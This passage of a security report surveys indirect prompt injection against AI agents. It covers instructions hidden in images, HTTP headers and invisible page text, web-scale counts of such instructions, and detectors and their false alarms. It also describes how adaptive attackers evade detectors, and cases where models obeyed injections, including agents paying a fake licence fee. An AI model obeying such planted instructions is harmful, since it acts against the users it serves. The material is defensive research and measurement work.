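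GhostCommit should be one of the easier image attacks to detect because the text in the image is legible. A reviewer could open the PNG and read it, or the project could run OCR on every new image and pass the output to a text filter.

### Pictures that stand for commands

A picture can carry instructions without containing any words for OCR to find. In *Securing Agentic AI*, NVIDIA's security testers describe rebuses, picture puzzles in which each drawing stands for a word. A model shown a printer, a person waving and a globe wrote a program to print "Hello, World". A sleeping person, a dot and a stopwatch suggested a command to pause a program. Other puzzles represented commands to read or delete a file. The one for reading used a drawing of a cat, because "cat" is also a Unix command that displays files.

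NVIDIA attributes this partly to *early fusion*, a design used in Meta's Llama 4. The model's software processes an image in these steps:

1. It resizes the image and divides it into patches.
2. A vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows.
3. The software converts these embeddings to the same form as those for words and puts both into one sequence.
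4. The model processes the whole sequence together, starting from its first layer.

A patch showing a stop sign can therefore have an embedding close to that of the word "stop". The model can connect a picture with a command without first turning the picture into text, so a filter may have no intermediate text to inspect. NVIDIA also points out that developers train models to solve visual puzzles, which makes the models better at interpreting rebuses.

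The clerk would see everything in these pictures, a cat and a document, but probably wouldn't read them as a command. A supplier could use a rebus to suggest a common action, but would find it very hard to draw a particular bank account number or email address without letters or digits.

NVIDIA recommends checking a model's output before the model runs code, opens files or changes a system, and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. This could catch a deletion command even if an input filter had missed the pictures that prompted it. The evidence for the attack is a handful of videos, with no success rates. It is also easier to explain why a model would solve a puzzle its user uploaded than why it would abandon the user's task because of a puzzle on someone else's web page. NVIDIA's examples don't test the second case.

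## How common are hidden instructions on the web, and how often do models obey them?

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far, so those attacks can't show what a browsing agent would meet on ordinary websites. To find out, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

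Running a classifier on that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases. They collected typical wordings from earlier studies and attack reports, then swapped in synonyms until they had 3,963 phrases. The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and judged which ones were really addressed to a model. They kept 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages and eleven hosts per million.

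The study's total is higher, at 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two indexes of internet-facing servers. The researchers searched these indexes for servers that matched their phrases, so the extra 1,757 hosts add variety to the collection but can't show how common the instructions are.

### Where the instructions are

| Carrier | Instances | Share | Hosts |
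| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | 1,648 |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 | 30% | 330 |
| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 | 13% | 76 |
| Comments | 675 | 4% | 48 |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | 68 |

Just over half of the instances are in HTTP headers, nearly all in two invented fields, X-AI and X-LLM. Plain text, HTML, tree snapshots and screenshots leave headers out, so most browsing agents would never receive these instructions.

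Of the locations in the table, browsers display only ordinary HTML elements, so 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that visitors don't see. The researchers loaded the pages for the other 4,608 in January 2026 and judged 2,703 instructions hidden and 236 visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared from their pages, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Visible instructions made up 8% of those the researchers could check, and 236 is a minimum because some of those they couldn't check may also have been visible.

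Even that may be too low. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, but most people can read text that falls slightly short of it. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which could include text a person would reach by scrolling.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a newer study for the security firm Signals Corps, examined only the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 Common Crawl. It found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites, but nearly all of them just pointed agents to another resource, usually llms.txt, a file that a site publishes for AI systems. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

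Andrews also checked whether a header could reach an agent. In Claude Code, everyday jobs such as checking that a site was up showed the model the headers. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku didn't act on them by default, but they obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions. That isn't very surprising, since the user had asked for it, but people do write prompts like that.

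### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by purpose. An instance could have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances | Typical request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the model | 8,894 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Don't reuse this text or these personal details |
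| Expose bots | 3,096 | Put a telltale phrase in a form or job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task, for no evident reason |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Recommend this product, or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret key |

The researchers class disruptive instructions as offensive, and some are, including 157 instructions to run commands, some of which would delete files or database tables. But a site owner who tells crawlers to return random numbers may only want them to stay away. The host counts support this interpretation. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both.

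The instructions are also very repetitive. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, of which 54 cover 95% of instances. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, is on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly half the total. The X-LLM header is on 1,017 hosts, so these are probably the same sites, and some shared software or hosting setup may add the header automatically. If so, the number of people who chose to write to AI systems is far smaller than the number of hosts.

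Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction in that copy.

### What a keyword search misses

According to the study, 99% of the instances try to replace the model's current task, and the researchers conclude that defenders should look for this pattern first. But many of their search phrases were typical ways of telling a model to drop its instructions, so they were bound to find mostly instances of this kind. In Liao and colleagues' attack, invisible form fields carried text describing them as the right place for the user's details, and a search for override phrases would probably have missed them. It would certainly miss a payment button with the accessible name "Download PDF".

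Images are the largest gap. The search covered only text, so it couldn't find faint lettering in a screenshot, words that appear when a picture shrinks, or even large black letters in a PNG. The other field studies in this section don't count instructions in images either, so this evidence doesn't show whether such instructions are rare or common on the web.

The search also missed instructions in other languages and instructions that a script decodes after the page loads. Common Crawl has little social media, few pages behind a login, and no private email.

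A site can also show its instruction only to AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a page without it. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. Those 136 had the information they needed to serve it a different page, though the headers don't show whether they did. Khodayari and colleagues accept most of these limits and call their count a lower bound.

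### How often models obeyed

To test whether the instructions work, the researchers picked 100 different ones at random, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in each of four forms and checked all 5,200 answers by hand. The models obeyed the instructions in 81 answers, or 1.6%.

| Form of the page | Obeyed | Failed to give a usable answer | Obeyed, leaving out failures |
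| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Tree snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response (headers and HTML) | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, obeyed hidden instructions most often, in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The ten larger models obeyed 31 times in 4,000 runs, about 27 of them on plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, obeyed five times in 800 runs, all on plain text.

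Those two models also pointed out the injected instruction in a quarter of their runs, while the small models did so in about one run in twenty. In six runs, a model pointed out the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates don't measure how likely a given page is to mislead a given agent. Each distinct instruction was counted once, no matter how many sites used it. The models could also only write a summary, so the experiment shows how often they followed a page's instructions in their summaries, not how often an agent would have clicked, paid or sent something.

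### Does markup warn the model?

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the lower rate on HTML to the clues in its markup, which flattening removes.

Model failures probably explain little of the gap between HTML and plain text. Many HTML pages were longer than a model could take in, and a model that produces nothing can't obey. But when the failures are left out, as in the last column of the table, the rate on HTML only rises from 1.1% to 1.4%, still about a third of the rate on plain text. The longest pages may have had the most effective instructions, but those instructions would have had to be several times more effective to close the gap.

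Some forms of the page may also have lacked the instruction, but that can't explain the result for HTML, which contains everything the plain text does. An instruction in a header reaches the model only in the raw response. Stripping the tags from a page removes comments and metadata, as in Saxton's test, where the extractor dropped two of six instructions. If anything, these missing instructions make plain text look safer than it is, since a model can't obey an instruction it never received.

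Missing instructions could explain part of the difference for snapshots, because a snapshot leaves out undisplayed elements that plain text usually keeps. The paper doesn't list the carriers of the 100 sampled instructions, so readers can't tell how many were missing from each form.

Length is harder to rule out. In HTML, a one-line instruction may sit among thousands of lines of code, and the model could pass over it without noticing that it was hidden. The raw responses give this explanation some support. They contain the same markup plus the headers, and the models obeyed in only about three of 1,300 runs, compared with about 14 for the HTML. However, the headers could also have given the models a further clue about where the instruction came from.

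If markup works as a warning, models should also report injections more often when the markup is visible to them. The researchers found that the medium-sized and closed models pointed out injections at fairly high rates in all four forms, including plain text. Saxton's assistants also pointed out injections in plain text, and didn't obey a hidden line asking them to say that a £52 bin subscription was free.

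A fair test would give a model the same HTML with and without the styling that hides the instruction, so that the length and wording stayed almost the same. The study didn't include that comparison, so it shows that models obey more often when given plain text but doesn't establish why.

### Attempts and victims

Several companies published reports in 2026 of hostile instructions on live sites. They are better evidence of what attackers try than of what works.

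Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page advertising military glasses that contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. One was the SVG instruction mentioned earlier. Another was encoded text that a script decoded after a delay, so a scanner that read only the original page would miss it. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording instructions across the pages it had collected.

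In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the instructions were in plain, visible text. That share is far larger than Khodayari and colleagues found, partly because Unit 42's categories don't include headers. Unit 42's examples of visible text include sentences in page footers, which few people read. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages come from, so it's hard to compare the two studies any further.

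Google also searched Common Crawl for hidden instructions. It used phrases to find candidates, classified them with its Gemini model and had people check the results. In April 2026 it reported finding pranks and attempts to influence AI summaries, promote a business or keep AI agents away, including one that lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

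Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so this could be a small increase in a small number. It says it found few advanced attacks, even though researchers had already published working ones.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, lists attempts to steal an API key, delete a backup and send $5,000 through PayPal, along with a site that tells AI models to credit its author and mention cows in their summaries. Four of the ten instructions, including the PayPal one, were in HTML comments, which an agent that reads plain text or the accessibility tree wouldn't receive. Sewani calls the PayPal instruction a weapon ready for immediate use, but doesn't identify anyone who lost money.

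Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closest to showing harm. The security company found a fake documentation page for a Python library, aimed at coding agents that search for help with an error. Its off-screen text and structured data contained instructions to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly required to fix the error. The page offered payment by card or by transfer to a cryptocurrency wallet.

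Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and tried it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real money was at risk. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts requested on the page, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. Human visitors could also see the payment options, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it.

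Zscaler's other case was a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text claiming to be the official version. When the researchers gave the models the real site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. Zscaler overstates its results by describing them as "measurable real-world impact", because it tested real websites with a simulated agent and simulated purchases.

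The reports also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some attackers twice. The page with the $5,000 request is on both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's. A page designed to make agents buy running shoes is on Unit 42's list and among the sites that Zscaler links to the fake Python library.

None of the four reports identifies a person or company whose agent obeyed hidden instructions. However, the researchers examined web pages, not the logs of agents that had visited them, so they could have missed such cases. Cases could also go unreported, because someone whose agent paid $3 for a useless key might never find out why.

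### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies test their models against much stronger attacks. For browsing agents, Anthropic has published the most detail. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's additional safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments. The attacker was *adaptive*, meaning it changed its approach in response to what the model did.

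Opus 5 did far better, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. This result may not be directly comparable with the 31.5% figure, because The Decoder describes Opus 5's resistance in Anthropic's own software, which could include safeguards that were absent when the 31.5% was measured. A separate benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan shows a smaller improvement. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases with Opus 4.8 and 2.0% with Opus 5. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection, and newer models have followed.

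On OpenAI's robustness measure, where higher is better, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. VentureBeat warns against comparing these scores with Anthropic's figures, since OpenAI used known attacks on a single type of system. Google's model card for Gemini 3 discusses injection but gives no rate, and VentureBeat found none from Meta.

These figures don't show which carriers are most dangerous. One Anthropic system card's contents list groups the results under coding, computer use and browser use, with no heading for hidden text, accessibility labels, PDFs or images. A developer can learn that browsing was riskier than coding for some models, but not whether removing ARIA labels would have made a difference.

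### Why adaptive attackers do better

Opus 4.8's 31.5% is about twenty times the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured, even though most of their models were much weaker. One reason attackers in laboratory tests do well is that they get many tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

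The table compares this formula with results for two older models. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat and cover the model working through a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
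| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Repetition helps the attacker, but less than the formula predicts. The attempts aren't independent, because some situations are easy to attack and in others nearly every attack fails. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 didn't fail once in 200 attempts. In another setting, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still a poor result if an attacker can try that many times.

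Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is a rate per attempt. The test attacks are also better than those found on the web. Anthropic's internal "Best-of-N" attacker combines techniques already known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment. Most instructions on the web are copies of a few templates, many over a year old, and models may well have seen them in training. The people who wrote them often wanted to annoy a crawler and had no particular user or tool in mind. MUZZLE's tailored instructions also worked far more often than a fixed template did.

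The task doesn't explain the difference either, because both tests involved summarising. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint test on a single email summariser with no defences, where a hidden instruction written for that system worked in every run. Khodayari and colleagues' models obeyed hidden instructions at most 8% of the time.

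In laboratory tests, researchers also make sure that the instruction reaches the model. On the web, an extractor may drop it, or the agent may never open the page. An attacker who sends one invoice to one company can't be sure the instruction will reach the model either, and normally can't see how the company's assistant responds. But if the company uses a commercial assistant, the attacker can subscribe to the same one, upload drafts of the invoice until one works, and then send it.

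## How well do detectors find hidden instructions?

A company could check the supplier's invoice for hidden instructions before its assistant reads it. Detectors do this in three main ways.

A *text classifier* is a text filter trained on examples to estimate whether any of the extracted text is an injected instruction. Extraction discards the colour of the white line, so the classifier can use only the wording.

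A *structure check* examines how the file or page displays its text. It could flag the white line for its color, regardless of its wording. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a design for protecting browsing agents, checks web pages this way, using the browser's style data for each piece of text. Its prototype looks mainly for transparent and tiny text and doesn't compute contrast, so it would probably miss the white line.

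A *view comparison* renders the page as an image, reads it with OCR, and looks for words that appear only in the extracted text. It should catch the line of white text without a rule for that color.

A detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms, so evaluating it takes at least two numbers. *Recall* is the share of injected files it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged files that are injected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

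### Text and structure together

*CrackedPDFs* tests text classifiers and structure checks on 29,322 synthetic PDFs. The researchers generated 4,983 one-page documents, including invoices, memos and course handouts, and hid instructions in copies of them. A third of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction. Each of these has a matched control, a harmless look-alike made from the same document. Without these controls, a detector might learn to recognise side effects of the software that made the files.

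The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, an open text classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 0.390 and a recall of 0.252, so it missed about three-quarters of the injected files. Two models that used only structural features, such as counts of white, tiny and off-page text, had F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651. A hybrid detector that combined structural features with extracted text had an F1 of 0.960. It missed two injected files and flagged 78 harmless ones.

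This comparison probably overstates how much a file's structure helps detection, because the researchers trained the hybrid on the benchmark's own attacks but used PromptGuard without further training. They also trained a text-only model on the same files. It got perfect scores on the test set, but they don't count this as evidence that it works, because it relied heavily on artificial phrases that a real attacker's PDF wouldn't contain. These included fixed markers that the software used to hide the instructions had put around each one, so that the researchers could check that the text was in the file.

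The researchers removed the markers from the text they gave the hybrid. They don't report results for a text-only model trained on the cleaned text, so we can't tell how much of the hybrid's score comes from structure. When they retrained the hybrid with randomly shuffled labels, its performance fell to chance. That rules out some mistakes in the test, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut like the marker, because random labels would make the shortcut useless too.

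The hybrid did badly on acrostics, where the first letters of successive lines or words spell out a message. When trained without acrostics, it scored the injected file above its matched control in only 42.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the hybrid learned to recognize particular hiding methods and can fail on a new one. A missed acrostic may do little harm, because a model would have to notice and decode it before obeying, and the benchmark doesn't test whether any model would.

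### Why most alerts could be false

Two misses and 78 false alarms in 2,919 files sounds excellent, but a third of those files were injected. Most companies would receive far fewer. Suppose the share is one in a thousand, and a company runs the hybrid on 100,000 files:

- 100 files are injected, and the hybrid flags 971/973 of them, or about 100.
- 99,900 files are harmless, and the hybrid flags 78/1,946 of them, or about 4,000.

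precision ≈ 100 ÷ (100 + 4,000) ≈ 2.4%

Somebody would have to look through about 40 harmless files for each real attack, and would probably soon stop looking carefully.

The 4,000 figure depends on what ordinary files look like, though. The hybrid was right on 95.9% of the 973 injected test files and their 973 matched, harmless look-alikes, which means it made about 80 errors. Two were the missed attacks, so about 78 were false alarms on the look-alikes, or 8% of them. It flagged at most one of the other 973 harmless files.

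The real rate could be much better or worse than 4%. If every ordinary file resembled the look-alikes, the company would get about 8,000 false alerts. If only one in a hundred did, those files would produce about 80 false alerts, fewer than the number of real attacks. The benchmark isn't enough to determine the real rate because all its documents came from fourteen templates.

The share of injected files also varies a great deal. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight pages per million on the public web. At the other extreme, Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, describes a study of 200,000 résumés from a hiring platform, in which at least 1% contained hidden instructions. The table applies the hybrid's error rates to each share. (The web figure is only for scale, since the hybrid reads PDFs.)

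| Share of files that are injected | True alerts per 100,000 files | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 per million (public web) | About 1 | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 per thousand (the example above) | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 per hundred (résumés) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

Recruiters' figures are harder to interpret. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Some of that text may be invisible keywords, an older trick for getting past software that searches for terms like "Microsoft Excel". The Independent reports a lower estimate, 1%, from the hiring platform Greenhouse.

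A real product has had the same problem with false alerts. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected pages that a browsing agent had read for its users over about a year. They took every page the agent's classifier had flagged, about 603,000, and a sample of pages containing suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three strong models vote twice on each of the remaining 1,092,957 pages. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, got the required four votes out of six. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, about nine in ten of its flags were false by the voting models' standard.

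### Comparing the text with the page

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a view comparison for PDFs and web pages. The program works in four steps:

1. It extracts the text in blocks and records where each block is on the page.
2. It looks in each block for wording similar to any of ten phrases typical of hidden instructions.
3. It makes a picture of the area that each suspicious block occupies and runs OCR on it.
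4. It reports any suspicious words that OCR didn't find.

The second step saves time, since OCR is slow. It also prevents alarms about hidden text that doesn't look like an instruction, while the comparison prevents alarms about instructions that anyone can see. (A paper about prompt injection may be full of those.)

OCR can read text that is too faint for people to see, so a detector that uses it could mistake hidden text for visible text. PhantomLint reduces this problem by blurring low-contrast areas before running OCR.

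Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. Of these, 26 were simple files made for the test, covering nine ways to hide text, and PhantomLint detected the hidden instruction in every one. Another 119 were real documents from the web, mostly résumés and research papers. PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 that had one and did not flag the six where the instruction was visible.

The remaining 3,257 documents were papers accepted by ICML in 2025. PhantomLint wrongly flagged three of them, a false-positive rate of 0.092%. OCR had failed on non-English letters in two and on very small print in the third. At that false-positive rate, a company with 100,000 files and 100 attacks would get about 92 false alerts, so if PhantomLint found every attack, about half of its alerts would be real.

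PhantomLint probably wouldn't find every attack. Murray collected most of the 113 documents by searching Google for phrases known from hidden instructions, and some of those phrases are also on PhantomLint's list. An instruction in unusual words would be less likely to turn up in that search or match the list. ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

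The list covers general attempts to override a model's instructions, along with phrases about reviewing papers and hiring people. The white line on the supplier's invoice asks for a different bank account, so it might not match the list. If it doesn't, PhantomLint won't compare it with the page. An account number swapped by an altered font wouldn't match the list.

Comparing every word on every page would catch both, but it would take longer, and any OCR mistake could cause a false alarm. PhantomLint already took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, 100,000 files would take 79 days.

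### Harmless hidden text

Each kind of harmless hidden text causes different problems for a detector.

A structure check that flags all invisible text would flag every scanned PDF with a searchable text layer. A view comparison does better, because the same words appear in the scanned image. But the comparison reads the image with OCR, and the text layer usually comes from OCR too, so a smudged word may still cause a false alarm if the two programs read it differently.

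Text for screen readers is harder for a view comparison to handle because it is missing from the displayed page. Web developers use it to give blind users messages such as "Skip to main content" or "Opens in a new window". Some of it is phrased as an instruction, so a text classifier could get it wrong too.

Any visitor can open a collapsed menu with a click and read its text. Before the click, the text is in the HTML but not in a screenshot, so a detector that simply compares the two would report it as hidden. A browsing agent may need that text to find the right page.

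In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) measured how far detectors' accuracy falls when a page contains harmless elements that resemble places where attackers hide instructions, such as comments, hidden form fields and accessibility text. Across more than 20 detection models, average accuracy was 90.2% on pages with none of these elements and 81.2% on pages with three. Adding more made little difference. Some of the added elements were visible text that a model had rewritten to resemble an attack, so hidden elements may not account for the whole drop.

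### Detectors for web pages

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own detector, BrowseSafe, which Perplexity released publicly. It is a text classifier that reads a page's HTML, so it can use the markup as well as the words. It splits a long page into chunks and flags the page if any chunk looks malicious.

On 3,680 synthetic test pages, BrowseSafe had a recall of 0.841, a precision of 0.978 and an F1 of 0.904, and took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hadn't had the same training, reached an F1 of 0.863 but took 23 to 36 seconds. PromptGuard-2, a newer version of Meta's classifier, had a recall of at most 0.221, close to PromptGuard's result on PDFs.

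BrowseSafe's precision looks good because about half of the benchmark's pages were malicious. Its results imply that it flagged about 1.7% of harmless pages. If one page in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 5% of its alerts would be correct.

Detectors generally found instructions in hidden elements more easily than instructions in visible text. Zhang and colleagues inserted the hidden instructions directly but had a model blend the visible ones into the surrounding text, so the difference may come from how the instructions were written rather than where they were placed. Placement does matter when it's new to the detector. When the researchers tested BrowseSafe on placements left out of its training, its F1 fell to 0.788, compared with 0.863 when they left out whole types of attack.

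BrowseSafe++ is a newer and larger benchmark, with 38,675 pairs of pages, each containing an attacked page and the same page without the injection. Most of the injections come from real websites. Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, and compared them with general-purpose models.

| Form of the page | Trained detector: F1 | Harmless pages flagged | GPT-6 Astra: F1 | Harmless pages flagged |
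| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTML | 0.983 | 1.4% | 0.916 | 14.3% |
| Markdown | 0.933 | 7.4% | 0.913 | 15.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 0.930 | 5.8% | 0.916 | 13.8% |
| Screenshot | 0.933 | 6.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The trained detector did much better with HTML than with Markdown, while GPT-6 Astra did about equally well with both. The detector may have learned to use markup that reveals an injection. It may also have learned a shortcut, as the text-only model did in *CrackedPDFs*. To protect people's privacy, Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite each page's text but left the injection unchanged, so the injection could stand out as the only text on an attacked page that the model hadn't rewritten.

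The benchmark also provides fairly little evidence about hidden text. The researchers checked that each injection appeared in all four forms of the page, including the screenshot, which should rule out most invisible instructions. They put only about 8% of the injections in categories such as comments, hidden text, attributes and accessibility labels.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a browsing agent than for a company checking files, because one task may take the agent through many pages. If a detector wrongly flags 7.4% of Markdown pages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 harmless pages is

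1 − (1 − 0.074)²⁰ ≈ 79%

An agent might still finish its task without the page a detector flagged. In one test on harmless pages, an agent completed 97.9% of its tasks without the detector and 91.2% with it.

Skipping the detector and trusting the agent to notice injections seems to be a mistake, because models can follow injections that they flag when asked only to look for attacks. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the test counted even partial compliance as following and the prompt told the models to finish the job without stopping for confirmation.

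### Attackers who know the detector

All the detection rates so far are for attacks written without the detector in mind. An attacker who knows which detector a company uses can evade it more often.

An attacker can try to evade a text classifier by rewording or translating the instruction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to detect, with an average accuracy of 76%. An attacker can also get past a structure check by choosing a hiding method that its rules don't cover. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with built-in safety filters, and it let through eight of their 11 kinds of invisible text. Their own scanner detected all 25 of their PDF types, but they tested it on the files they had written its rules for.

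A detector that compares a file's extracted text with the rendered page is harder to evade by hiding text in a new way. But an attacker can avoid the phrases on PhantomLint's list, or put the instruction in ordinary black print on a later page, where the extracted text and the rendered page match. An instruction inside an image would also get past PhantomLint because it never appears in the extracted text.

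Attackers can also often test their instructions in private. PhantomLint's code and BrowseSafe's model are public, so anyone can download them and keep changing an instruction until the detector misses it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, researchers at the security firm Lasso used standard techniques to get 36% of their attacks past BrowseSafe within hours.

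*BrowseSafe++* has the best test of an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues set up 1,024 tasks for an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each with an injection from the benchmark and a goal for the attacker. If an injection failed, one model reviewed the agent's actions and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The researchers ran the test with and without their trained detector, which checked each Markdown page and replaced any page it flagged with a notice.

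| Attempts allowed | Attack success rate without the detector | With the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but after 64 attempts the attacker still succeeded on most tasks. It helped somewhat more when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, and not just give a false answer. For those goals, it reduced the success rate after 64 attempts from 82.1% to 66.7%. The detector also raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, which could matter if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but not much if the attacker can practise on a private copy.

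Neither *CrackedPDFs* nor Murray tested an attacker who adapts to the detector, so there is no similar figure for PDFs. The *BrowseSafe++* result makes it doubtful that their detection rates would stay as high against such an attacker.

In 14 of the 862 successful attacks against the protected agent, the detector blocked the page but the attacker still achieved their goal. In some of these cases, the goal was only to disrupt the task. Someone could therefore keep agents away from a forum thread by posting an obvious injection in it, so that the detector blocks the page.

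## What do sanitizing and format allowlists remove?

*Sanitizing* means removing or rewriting parts of a file or page before the model receives it. Unlike a detector, it doesn't have to judge whether the file contains an injected instruction. If a company deletes all invisible text from the supplier's invoice, it removes the white line whatever its wording, but it also removes any harmless invisible text.

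| Cleaning step | What it removes | What survives | What people or agents lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete undisplayed elements | Blocks that the page's styling switches off | White, tiny, covered and off-screen text | Collapsed menus, and labels that visible buttons borrow |
| Delete comments | HTML comments | Instructions anywhere else | Notes to contributors, and explanations in code |
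| Drop labels that contradict the visible text | A "Download PDF" label on an "Approve payment" button | False labels on icons, which have no visible text to contradict | Honest labels that paraphrase the visible text |
| Re-encode images | Metadata, and anything attached to the end of the file | Anything in the pixels | Captions, dates, locations and copyright notices |
| Rasterize SVGs | Titles, descriptions, comments and text outside the drawing | Visible and faint text | Icon names, and the ability to edit the drawing |
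| Rebuild PDFs from page images | The text layer, fonts, annotations and metadata | Anything printed on the page, however faintly | Search, links, form fields and support for screen readers |

### Images and drawings

A program re-encodes the supplier's JPEG by decoding it into pixels and writing only those pixels to a new file. This removes the caption field and any ZIP archive attached to the end. In *Multimodal prompt injection*, Christian Schneider (2026) recommends stripping or checking metadata and says most teams don't do it. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how much this reduces attacks, but the mechanism is simple enough to trust. The main risk is that some image tools copy the metadata into the new file, so developers have to check that theirs doesn't.

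Some metadata affects how a picture looks. Phones often store a photo sideways and record the rotation needed to display it upright in an EXIF field. A sanitizer that removes this field without first rotating the image can leave a scanned invoice sideways.

Schneider also recommends JPEG recompression and slight blurring, which damage data hidden in individual pixel values. A 2025 study that Schneider cites estimated that these steps, combined with anomaly detectors and monitoring of the model's behaviour, make such attacks about three-quarters less effective. The estimate covers the whole combination, so it doesn't show how much the image processing contributes. Recompression and blurring did almost nothing against Zhao and colleagues' pictures, whose letters are in the broad areas of light and dark. Shrinking an image while re-encoding it can also reveal text that wasn't visible at full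 size.

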